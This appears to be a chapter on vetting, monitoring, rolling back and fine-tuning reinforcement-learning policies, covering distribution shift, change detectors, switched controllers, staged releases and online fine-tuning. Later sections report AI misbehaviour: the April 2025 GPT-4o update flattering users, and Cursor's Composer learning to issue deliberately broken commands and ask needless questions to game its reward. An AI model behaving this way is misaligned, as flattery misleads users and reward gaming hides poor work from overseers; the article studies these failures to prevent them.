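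Vetted policies can perform much worse when conditions change during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 robot policies, as released by their developers, on eight tasks and introduced 20 kinds of change while the robot was working, such as moving the target object, blocking the camera's view or delaying the commands. The average success rate fell by 26.5 percentage points, and every policy lost at least 16.7. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8 percent of attempts under standard conditions and π0.5 in 93.3 percent, but with the changes FastWAM succeeded in 70.1 percent and π0.5 in 73.8 percent. Choosing between them by their standard scores would therefore have selected the policy that did worse under the changes.

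These results all come from simulation, and the 26.5-point average depends on which changes the researchers included, so it does not predict the loss in a particular factory. The results do show that tests of single changes can mislead. Five policies succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of attempts under one change and 87 to 99 percent under another, but in 9 to 13 percent under both together. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the starting situation, the sensors, how the policy's choices are carried out, the environment's response and the reward, and argues that coping with one is no evidence of coping with another.

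The UCB rule is slow to notice such a change because it averages over all past episodes. Suppose a candidate has crossed the ledge safely 1,000 times when the ledge ices over, and it then falls in 20 percent of episodes. Another candidate falls in 5 percent of episodes, with or without ice. The first candidate's average success rate takes about 333 episodes on the ice, including about 67 falls, to drop to 0.95. The uncertainty bonus makes the rule try the second candidate in some episodes before then, but the old successes keep the first one in use. An average over the last 50 episodes would reach 0.95 after about 13 episodes on the ice, but it would be noisier when conditions are stable.

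### Detecting a change, and going back

A more systematic answer is to test for a change and start the search again when the test finds one. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, combine an ordinary selection rule with a change detector. One of their detectors splits a candidate's n scores after episode k and computes

evidence = k × KL(m₁, m) + (n − k) × KL(m₂, m)

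Here m₁ is the average score before the split, m₂ the average after it, and m the average of all n scores. KL(p, q) measures how far apart two success rates p and q are, and for scores of 0 and 1 it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The detector checks every split and raises an alarm if the evidence for any of them exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a candidate crossed the ledge in 98 of its first 100 episodes and in 14 of the next 20, for an overall success rate of 0.933. The log-likelihood ratio for a change after episode 100 is 2.4 + 5.0 = 7.4, so these results are about 1,600 times more probable if the success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.70 than if it stayed at 0.933. With a threshold of 7, the system would discard all its scores and start again. Small changes take much longer to detect, because the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the change.

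A detector can only test candidates that run, and a good selection rule soon stops running the poor ones. If the ice makes a neglected candidate the best one, the detector will miss the change. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore force the system to keep running every candidate on a schedule, including the worst. With five candidates and an exploration rate of 5 percent, each cycle of 100 episodes contains one forced run of each candidate and leaves 95 episodes to the selection rule. Over 10,000 episodes, a candidate that falls 30 percent of the time gets 100 forced runs and falls about 30 times. Without the schedule, the UCB rule with β = 1 would run it about ten times, and it would fall about three times.

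Detection is also slow in this method because only the forced runs feed the detector. At one forced run per 100 episodes, the 20 bad runs in the example would take 2,000 episodes to collect. An earlier version, *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025), feeds every run into the detector, so it can find a change in the candidate currently in use much sooner. In both versions, the forced runs can reveal a change that doesn't show in the policy currently in use, but only if it alters another candidate's scores. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with changes that leave the deployed policy's behaviour unchanged, and argues that targeted tests are needed to reveal them. For example, if no candidate ever brakes hard, a delivery robot with worn-out brakes will behave normally under all of them, so engineers have to test the brakes deliberately to find the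 fault.

After an alarm, engineers can roll back to an earlier policy. This works if the new policy is at fault, but not if the world has changed, because the earlier policy was also trained on data from before the change. Sadeghian and colleagues add a third possibility, faulty input data, which can look just like a real change. If a sensor breaks and the system retrains on its readings, the new model learns from false data. Their system therefore blocks retraining after a rollback caused by bad data until the data recover or a long time limit passes. But after a rollback caused by poor performance, it allows an emergency exception.

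Experiments on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial, give mixed support for this design. Compared with a system that retrained at every alarm, it retrained needlessly before a real change only an eighth to a third as often. But when the penalty for retraining was small, the systems that retrained often scored better overall than the six simpler policies' less active members. On the stream designed to show the value of rollback after data corruption, the system did roll back but still scored lower than systems that simply retrained. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. It counted every error equally, so a system would gain little by preventing a few very serious ones.

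### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The selection rule optimises the score, even when the score rewards the harm itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this problem in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable.

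The candidate went through four kinds of check before release. Offline evaluations of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new model. Experienced staff also tried the model themselves. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems.

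OpenAI had good numbers but a vague unease about the model, and it launched it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, the company could see the problem in usage data and user feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

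A larger or longer A/B test of the same kind would not have revealed the fault, because flattery raises approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 60 percent of the old model's answers and 64 percent of the new model's, and that the extra approval comes entirely from flattery. Over 100,000 conversations, the UCB rule with β = 1 would use the old model in about 540 and the new one in the rest. Its regret would be very low, and running more conversations would only increase the share that goes to the worse model.

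The A/B test was also weaker than it looked for two other reasons. First, thumbs-up data had helped train the model, and thumbs-up rates were also among the test's measures, so the test could not independently check that signal. Second, users rate an answer within seconds, but the harm from a chatbot that agrees with everything may build up over weeks. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should improve the score, but a score that takes a month to arrive delays every decision that depends on it, including whether to withdraw a bad model.

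The obvious remedy is to measure harm separately and let that measure block a release, however high the model scores. OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems. But a separate measure only covers harms that somebody has thought of and turned into a test. Before April 2025, the company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no release test for it. The staff who found the model slightly off came closest to detecting the fault, because they were judging the answers instead of counting approval. OpenAI now says that it will block launches based on such judgements even when A/B tests look good, which means a tester's taste will sometimes delay a good model.

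### Switching between good controllers

The safety argument also assumes that each candidate runs from start to finish, without switching to another partway through. Control engineers have long known that two controllers that each keep a machine steady can fail to do so when mixed. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveys the conditions under which switching is safe. A car with a manual gearbox is a familiar switched system because it responds differently to the throttle in each gear (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*).

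Here is a small example with a drone that has a sideways error and a tilt error, and two controllers that act once per step:

- Controller A removes the tilt error but leaves a sideways error twice as large as the old tilt error.
- Controller B removes the sideways error but leaves a tilt error twice as large as the old sideways error.

Either controller alone brings the drone to rest within two steps from any starting position. If A runs first, it turns a tilt error of 1 into a sideways error of 2, and at the next step it finds no tilt error to pass on, so both errors are zero. Alternating between them has a very different result:

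| Step | Controller | Sideways error | Tilt error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 16 |

After ten steps the error is 1,024 times its original size. Each controller makes the error larger for one step before removing it, and the switch always comes before the removal. Testing A and B separately would never reveal the problem. A smooth handover doesn't guarantee stability either. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* studies cases where the system can become unstable even though the two controllers agree exactly at the moment of switching.

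The usual remedy is a minimum time between switches, called the *dwell time*. Suppose that under every controller the error after t seconds is at most

M × e^(−βt) × (error at the start)

where M is how much the error can grow at first and β is now the rate at which it shrinks. If each controller runs for at least τ seconds, every turn multiplies the error by at most M × e^(−βτ). This is less than 1 when

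τ > ln(M) / β

If the error can double at first and then shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second, each controller has to run for more than 6.9 seconds. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain that an occasional shorter interval is harmless if the average is long enough. With an average dwell time of 10 seconds and an allowance of two extra switches, a system may switch up to eight times in a minute, sometimes in quick succession.

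Some sets of controllers remain stable however they are switched. This holds if a single measure of error always falls under every controller, since no order of controllers can then make it rise. It also holds for stable linear controllers whose effects are the same in either order, and *Lie-algebraic stability criteria for switched systems* (Agrachev and Liberzon, 2001) proves it under a much weaker algebraic condition. The controllers in the drone example don't meet the condition on order, because applying A and then B gives a different result from applying B and then A. Engineers can rarely check such conditions, or work out M and β, when the candidates are large neural networks.

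Running one candidate per episode avoids the problem of switching between policies if the machine returns to a safe starting position between episodes. If it doesn't, as with traffic lights that run all day, the next candidate starts wherever the last one stopped, and engineers have to make episodes long enough to act as a dwell time. Handing control to a fallback policy in an emergency is also a switch. SOOPER does this at most once per episode and leaves the fallback policy in control until the end, which rules out rapid alternation. The fallback policy must still be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. A human who corrects single actions, as the expert does in Li and colleagues' second method, may cause a switch at any step.

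A candidate can also behave differently without being retrained if the machine carries out its commands differently. One change in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* that affected only task execution cut the success rate of 15 of the 17 policies to 5 percent or less, while the other two still succeeded in 72 and 87 percent of attempts. Engineers who update a robot's hardware or software after vetting a policy have, in effect, a new candidate.

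### Releasing in stages, with a way back

These problems are a reason to release a new policy in stages while the old one keeps running. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and the old version does some specific harm in one conversation out of 1,000. The new version does it in two, and engineers need two days to collect and check the evidence. If they release the new version to everyone, it does harm in 40,000 conversations, 20,000 more than the old version would have. If they release it to a random 1 percent of users, it does harm in about 400 conversations instead of 200. Chance alone would typically move the figure of 200 by about 14, so the engineers can be confident that the new version is worse, with a hundredth of the extra harm that a full release would have caused.

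Running both versions at the same time also helps to find the cause of a rise in harm. If harm rises only under the new version, that version is at fault, and rolling it back will remove the problem. If harm rises under both, the environment or the data have probably changed, and a rollback will achieve little. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these cases. Running both versions does require that users in the two groups have little influence on each other. On Lyft's platform they would affect each other, because both versions would draw on the same drivers.

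The staged release catches only what someone measures, and OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small group of users before releasing it widely. The harm measure therefore needs its own alarm, separate from the score. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one method, in which engineers estimate the rate of harm under normal conditions, choose a tolerance, and raise the alarm when the evidence shows that the running rate exceeds the normal rate by more than the tolerance. The method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, so engineers can check the figures as often as they like.

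These precautions can worsen overall results. Sadeghian and colleagues found that removing the canary stages, and with them any rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of their 13 streams when retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single prediction error. While a canary runs, most users stay with an outdated model. The precautions are worth this drawback if an error can injure someone, but not if the worst outcome is a bad film recommendation.

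Rolling back to an earlier version can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports tests on robot software in which sensor noise, delays or other disturbances began after an upgrade had gone live. The system successfully returned to the previous version in 79.6 percent of attempts. OpenAI's rollback succeeded but took a day, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

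Stopping the machine is the last resort, and it can also do harm. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested pausing the robot after a disturbance. Pausing raised the success rate of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points but lowered that of a fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, by 16. Replaying the planned movements from an undisturbed run lowered the success rate of all five. Engineers therefore have to test the stop procedure with each candidate it may interrupt, and from the awkward positions in which an interruption is likely.

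## When the chosen policy goes on learning

A selection rule can find the best policy in a set of candidates but cannot improve that policy. When Bozkurt and colleagues trained 16 candidates on data recorded from a random hopping policy, the best scored 3.8 out of 100. After 160,000 steps of testing and further training, their method produced a policy that scored 62.1.

Engineers call further training of a finished policy *fine-tuning*. They use it when the recorded data lacks the actions that would work best, when the environment has changed since the recording, or when no simulator is accurate enough to train in, for example because it would have to imitate the users of a coding tool.

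Fine-tuning brings back exploration over actions, because the algorithm can learn that another action beats the policy's usual one only if the policy sometimes takes it. If a candidate on the ledge falls in 0.5 percent of episodes and engineers fine-tune it with 1 percent random steps, it falls about 30 times in 1,000 episodes instead of 5. Each update also produces a policy that nobody has tested, so the earlier vetting goes out of date. Bista therefore warns that offline-to-online learning, the usual name for offline training followed by fine-tuning, "is not a loophole around safety". SOOPER is a form of fine-tuning with a guarantee on expected cost, but most methods have no such guarantee.

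### Why performance drops first

Fine-tuning often makes a policy worse before improving it. For a simulated four-legged robot, the candidate that Bozkurt and colleagues would have picked from offline estimates scored 47.8. Fine-tuning it with a budget of 160,000 steps lowered the score to 19.4, so engineers with only that budget would have done better to leave the policy unchanged. A budget of 320,000 steps raised the score to 58.2.

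The pessimism that protects an offline learner can make its policy worse during fine-tuning. Suppose that in some state action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 8, and a pessimistic algorithm has estimated them at 6 and 4. The policy correctly takes A. During fine-tuning it happens to try B, earns 8, and the algorithm raises B's estimate to 8. A's estimate is still 6, so the policy switches to B, the worse action, until exploration leads it back to A. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), a variant of conservative Q-learning, addresses this by not letting its pessimistic penalty push estimates below the return of a reference policy. With a floor of 8 in the example, A's estimate would be at least 8, so trying B would not lift B above A.

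The other cause is forgetting. A network fine-tuned only on new experience can lose what it learned from the old record, as the Pong agent did when it stopped seeing the forbidden zone.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured the drop on six simulated tasks. In two of them a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, in two a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, and in the others a robot hand opens a door or turns a pen. They trained each policy offline and then fine-tuned it for 400,000 steps without the old record. Their measure of the drop is the success rate at the start of fine-tuning minus the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 steps. These are averages over the six tasks for five of the methods:

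| Method | Success before fine-tuning | Drop in first 100,000 steps | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.3% | 38.5 points | 61.7% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 points | 69.2% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 points | 84.2% |
| PORL | 48.8% | 47.3 points | 79.2% |
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 points | 95.7% |

WSRL first collects some data with the finished policy and then switches to ordinary online learning. PORL keeps only the policy and learns new value estimates from scratch. Both eventually improved a great deal, but only after losing most of the policy's initial performance. Conservative Q-learning began the two kitchen tasks and the pen task with success rates between 58 and 70 percent and fell to zero on all three. A small drop is reassuring only if the policy was good to begin with, because a method that starts near zero can't fall far.

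### What prevents the drop, and what doesn't

An obvious remedy is to keep the old record in the training data, along with the penalty on unrecorded actions. Cho and colleagues tried this with conservative Q-learning on the kitchen, door and pen tasks:

| Old record | Penalty | Average drop | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 51 points | 67% |
| Kept | Removed | 50 points | 85% |
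| Kept | Kept | 40 points | 75% |

Keeping the record raised final success by 18 points but left the drop almost unchanged. Also keeping the penalty reduced both the drop and final success by 10 points. Nearly all of the reduction in the drop came from the pen task, where the drop was 28 points instead of 65. On the door task, the penalty made the drop larger. In a separate comparison that kept the penalty throughout, removing the record often caused a sharp early fall. The record therefore helps in some settings but does not reliably prevent a collapse.

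The researchers also tested how much wrong value estimates explain the collapse. They added a penalty that slowed changes in the value network and its estimates, but the policies still collapsed. Three statistics meant to detect faulty or unstable estimates did not reliably predict when the policies would collapse. Larger batches, different learning rates and more updates per step didn't consistently help either. Cho and colleagues conclude that steadying the estimates is not enough to prevent collapse, though they do not rule out bad estimates as a contributing cause.

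Their method, ANCHOR, restrains the policy instead. It trains the policy to maximise the average of

Q(s, a) − β × KL(current policy, pretrained policy)

where KL measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the anchor. β falls in a straight line to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task. For given estimates, the ideal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

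pretrained policy's probability × exp(Q/β)

Suppose the pretrained policy takes action A 95 percent of the time and B 5 percent, and a faulty estimate puts B one point above A. With β = 1, the anchored policy takes B 12.5 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, it takes B 89 percent of the time. While the anchor is strong, it limits the damage from a wrong estimate, and the learner has to correct the estimate before the anchor is gone.

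It may not always do this. On one kitchen task, ANCHOR's drop was 3 points in the first 100,000 steps but 22 points over all 400,000. On the other, the drop was 6 points in the first 100,000 steps and 15 over the whole run. Performance was lowest after step 100,000, when the anchor had lost more than 60 percent of its initial strength. Over the whole run, ANCHOR's average drop was 16.7 points, less than half that of any other method in the first table.

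Keeping the anchor at full strength prevents the early collapse but can also stop the policy from improving. Cho and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on regret:

regret ≤ T₁ × Δ + C × (sum of √δ over the anchored steps) + regret of ordinary learning for T₂ steps

T₁ is the length of the anchored phase, Δ is the gap between the best policy and the pretrained one, δ is how far the policy may move from the pretrained one at each step, and C is a constant. If the pretrained policy is 20 points below the best, each anchored episode loses about 20 points, so the anchored phase should be short when the pretrained policy is weak. The bound helps interpret the method but does not guarantee its performance, because a penalty does not enforce a fixed δ. The bound also covers only lost return, and once the anchor is removed it allows as much regret as an ordinary online learner would have.

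ANCHOR did little when the starting policy had nothing worth preserving. On a task where a robot hand moves an object, every method started near zero and stayed there, and in a larger maze ANCHOR ended below its starting success rate. Success rates also don't measure harm, since an arm that smashes a microwave scores zero, the same as one that fails to open it. Cho and colleagues did not test the method under hard safety constraints, but they point out that in healthcare or robotics a collapse could lead to harmful decisions during deployment.

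A similar anchor can shorten the online phase. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands. They penalised departures from a policy trained on demonstrations, kept the penalty constant for 100,000 steps and phased it out over the next 200,000. After a million steps in a simulator, the model succeeded in 93 percent of attempts in familiar scenes and 77 percent in unfamiliar ones. Ordinary online learning reached 75 and 64 percent after a million steps and took two million to reach 92 and 77 percent.

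Poyarkov and colleagues also started from the demonstration-trained policy and continued training it without the penalty. After a million steps, its success rate was 87 percent in familiar scenes and 69 percent in unfamiliar ones, so a good starting policy did not replace the penalty. They ran most configurations only twice, and they report success rates rather than accidents. Still, halving the number of training steps leaves less time for accidents.

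### Selecting and fine-tuning on one budget

Engineers with several candidates have to divide their trials between finding out which is best and making one of them better. In May 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a rule that does both:

1. Rank the 16 candidates by their off-policy estimates.
2. Fine-tune the first candidate for 10,000 steps, then measure its return over another 10,000.
3. Fit a simple model of how this candidate's return changes from round to round, and use it to simulate 100 possible futures for the rest of the budget.
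4. Give the candidate an optimistic score, which is the highest return it reaches at any future round in the 95th percentile of those simulations.
5. In the next round, fine-tune the candidate with the highest score. Candidates that have not yet run all start with the behaviour policy's return as their score.
6. When the budget runs out, choose the version with the highest measured return.

This applies the UCB idea to a candidate's future performance instead of its past performance. A candidate keeps running while it improves, and the next in line replaces it when it stalls. A budget of 160,000 steps allows only eight rounds, so at most half of the candidates can run.

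| Use of the budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No trials, highest offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that candidate only | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all 16, fine-tune none | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Forecast, fine-tune and switch | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Scores fall slightly with the larger budget because 100 is the best result possible within that budget. Fine-tuning the wrong candidate was much worse than testing all of them and training none. In one walking task, the best candidate scored 100 without fine-tuning, so no fine-tuning within the budget improved on it. The rule scored 97.5 there with 160,000 steps, while fine-tuning the candidate with the highest offline estimate lowered its score from 22.7 to 6.1.

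A follow-up in July by Bozkurt and colleagues used a budget of a million steps, divided into 200 rounds of 4,000 steps of training and 1,000 of testing. Every candidate gets one round first. The method then draws a straight line through each candidate's latest results, extends it a few rounds ahead, and computes

(best return so far − forecast) / width of the forecast's margin of error

It fine-tunes the candidate for which this number is smallest. Suppose the best return so far is 80. One candidate has a forecast of 70 with a margin of 5, so it must beat its forecast by two margins to set a new record. Another has a forecast of 60 with a margin of 20, so it must beat its forecast by only one margin and is fine-tuned in this round.

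Across 23 datasets, this rule averaged 82.3. Fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate with the whole budget averaged 64.3, and dividing the budget equally among all 16 averaged 63.1. Without fine-tuning, even the best candidate averaged 28.6, so keeping the candidates fixed hurt performance far more here than in the May experiments. The rule did worst in tasks where no candidate showed progress for a long time, such as those with a four-legged robot, where it averaged 53.6. With no trend to follow, it can use up the budget trying one candidate after another.

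Both studies measured only return. In the walking tasks a fall reduces reward, but neither study reports the number of falls. Under these rules, selection also loses its main safety advantage, that every policy has passed its checks before it runs. The July experiments ran for 200 rounds, and each round produced a new version that acted in the environment before anyone had tested it. Choosing the best version at the end protects its later users but not people who were near the robot during a bad round.

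### A pool from cautious to bold

HiP3, the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, chooses among its candidate policies at every step. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded data, then trains up to 100 policies inside the model with two aims, a high predicted return and low uncertainty in the model's predictions. The policies range from those that pursue return even where the predictions are uncertain to those that stay where uncertainty is low.

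The reason for keeping a pool is that the better attitude depends on the task. The researchers took a bold and a cautious policy from each of four pools, fine-tuned each for 100,000 steps without any switching, and averaged the scores, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Policy | Same task as the record | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 57.2 | 68.2 |
| Cautious | 86.2 | 33.8 |

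The changed task had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different reward weights. The order reversed in all four cases. A likely reason is that the cautious policy keeps to situations where the model is confident, but that confidence comes from data recorded under the old gravity. Such caution therefore protects against unfamiliar situations only as long as the familiar ones still work as they did.

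Before fine-tuning, HiP3 runs every policy in the pool once for up to 500 steps and keeps the five best. From then on, it uses a rule to choose one of the five at each step according to the state, and updates only the policy that acted. HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the same tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones. The next best method in the main comparison, which learned online from scratch, averaged 71.9 and 59.4.

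The trial runs for 100 policies can take up to 50,000 steps, which the researchers do not count in the budget of 100,000. Every policy in the pool gets a trial, however bold. Replacing the trials with fitted Q evaluation, which needs only recorded data, lowered the average on four changed tasks from 82.1 to 78.4. Engineers who worry about the boldest policies can therefore skip the trials and lose little return, at least on tasks like these.

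HiP3 also has an early drop, which averaged 7.9 points on four of the same tasks and 12.7 on their changed versions. The largest drop was 20.4 points, for a hopping robot on a changed task. Half of the 24 runs had recovered by about 12,000 steps, and all had by 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

These figures measure return, and "cautious" here means avoiding what the model is unsure about, which is not necessarily dangerous. The selection rule also learns from the immediate reward at each step, so if one policy throws the robot off balance and another is in control when it falls, the rule does not attribute the fall to the policy that caused it.

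### Learning from an expert's corrections

The second method that Li and colleagues propose starts with one offline model and a human expert who watches it work. When the expert disagrees with the model's action, the expert's action replaces it. The algorithm then trains on the correction by penalising the difference between the two actions. Over time the model should need fewer corrections.

Unlike an ordinary online learner, the corrected model learns from the expert that an action is bad before carrying it out. This requires the expert to notice the danger in time and to choose better actions than the model would.

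On the hopping task, the method reduced disagreements with the expert from 264 to 81. The highest-scoring of the five fixed candidates had 193, so fine-tuning one model produced closer agreement than choosing the best of five finished ones. Li and colleagues report that performance improved significantly within 200 trials.

A disagreement count comes closer to measuring harm than return does, but it gives every disagreement the same weight. A trained policy stood in for the expert and reviewed every step without tiring or hesitating. A person supervising a traffic system would miss some bad actions and correct some good ones, and the model would learn from both mistakes. Fewer corrections also don't prove that the model is safe without supervision. In the Pong experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the agent still occasionally entered the forbidden zone after the human stopped blocking it.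 Engineers need to test the fine-tuned model without the expert, as Yin and colleagues did when they disabled the operator's pedal.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor continually fine-tunes its models on real users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that the resulting Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. This shows that exploration on users can make a product less annoying, but a bad Tab suggestion does little harm. Composer edits files and runs terminal commands, so its mistakes can do more harm.

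According to Jackson and colleagues, each five-hour cycle of Composer's loop begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Before each release, the engineers test the new version with a suite that includes the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.

They also compared versions in A/B tests with users. Compared with the earlier model, 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the users' code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These are modest gains on measures that are close to what users want but don't include harm such as deleted files or security holes.

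When engineers test every version in the online loop, they choose every five hours between running the current policy and a new one. This resembles selecting among vetted policies and has the same safeguard, since a version that fails the tests never reaches users. But the new policies come from exploration on users, and each has only a few hours of evidence behind it.

Composer learned two bad behaviours, issuing broken commands and asking needless questions, that show how such a loop can go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the model expects to succeed at a task 20 percent of the time. A real attempt is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a deliberately broken command is worth 0 because the pipeline discards it. Breaking the command therefore scores better whenever the chance of success is below one half. The engineers fixed this by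 counting broken commands as failures.

Asking questions helped the model's score because part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. The habit is harder to recognise as a fault because a clarifying question is often the right response. Jackson and colleagues, who caught the problem through monitoring, write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward.

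A gradual change like this is hard to catch by testing each version before release. If every version edits slightly less than the last, each comparison may show no significant regression. If each release is 0.2 percent worse than the one before on some measure, too little for the tests to detect, the model will be 18 percent worse after 100 releases, or about three weeks at this pace. Engineers can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed old one, which makes the accumulated loss easier to detect.

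Rare failures are harder still, because engineers must start collecting evidence about them again with every release. A policy that has run 300,000 times without a particular failure probably has a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Engineers can apply that evidence to an updated policy, which has not yet run, only by assuming that a small change in the weights cannot introduce a rare fault, and nothing in the loop establishes that. Because each version is used only briefly, a faulty one reaches fewer people, provided the next version doesn't inherit the fault.

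Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulator, because people who are trying to get work done will complain. They will complain about broken commands and needless questions, but they are less likely to complain about faults they like, as OpenAI found when approval ratings favoured the GPT-4o update. Users may also accept working code with a security hole and never notice it.

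Longer vetting would help with all of these, but it would slow learning. Training works best on data from the version that engineers are about to update, and while a new version is being tested, users go on producing data with the old one. Engineers can pause training until the tests finish, or they can train on the old version's data. Jackson and colleagues say the second option makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.
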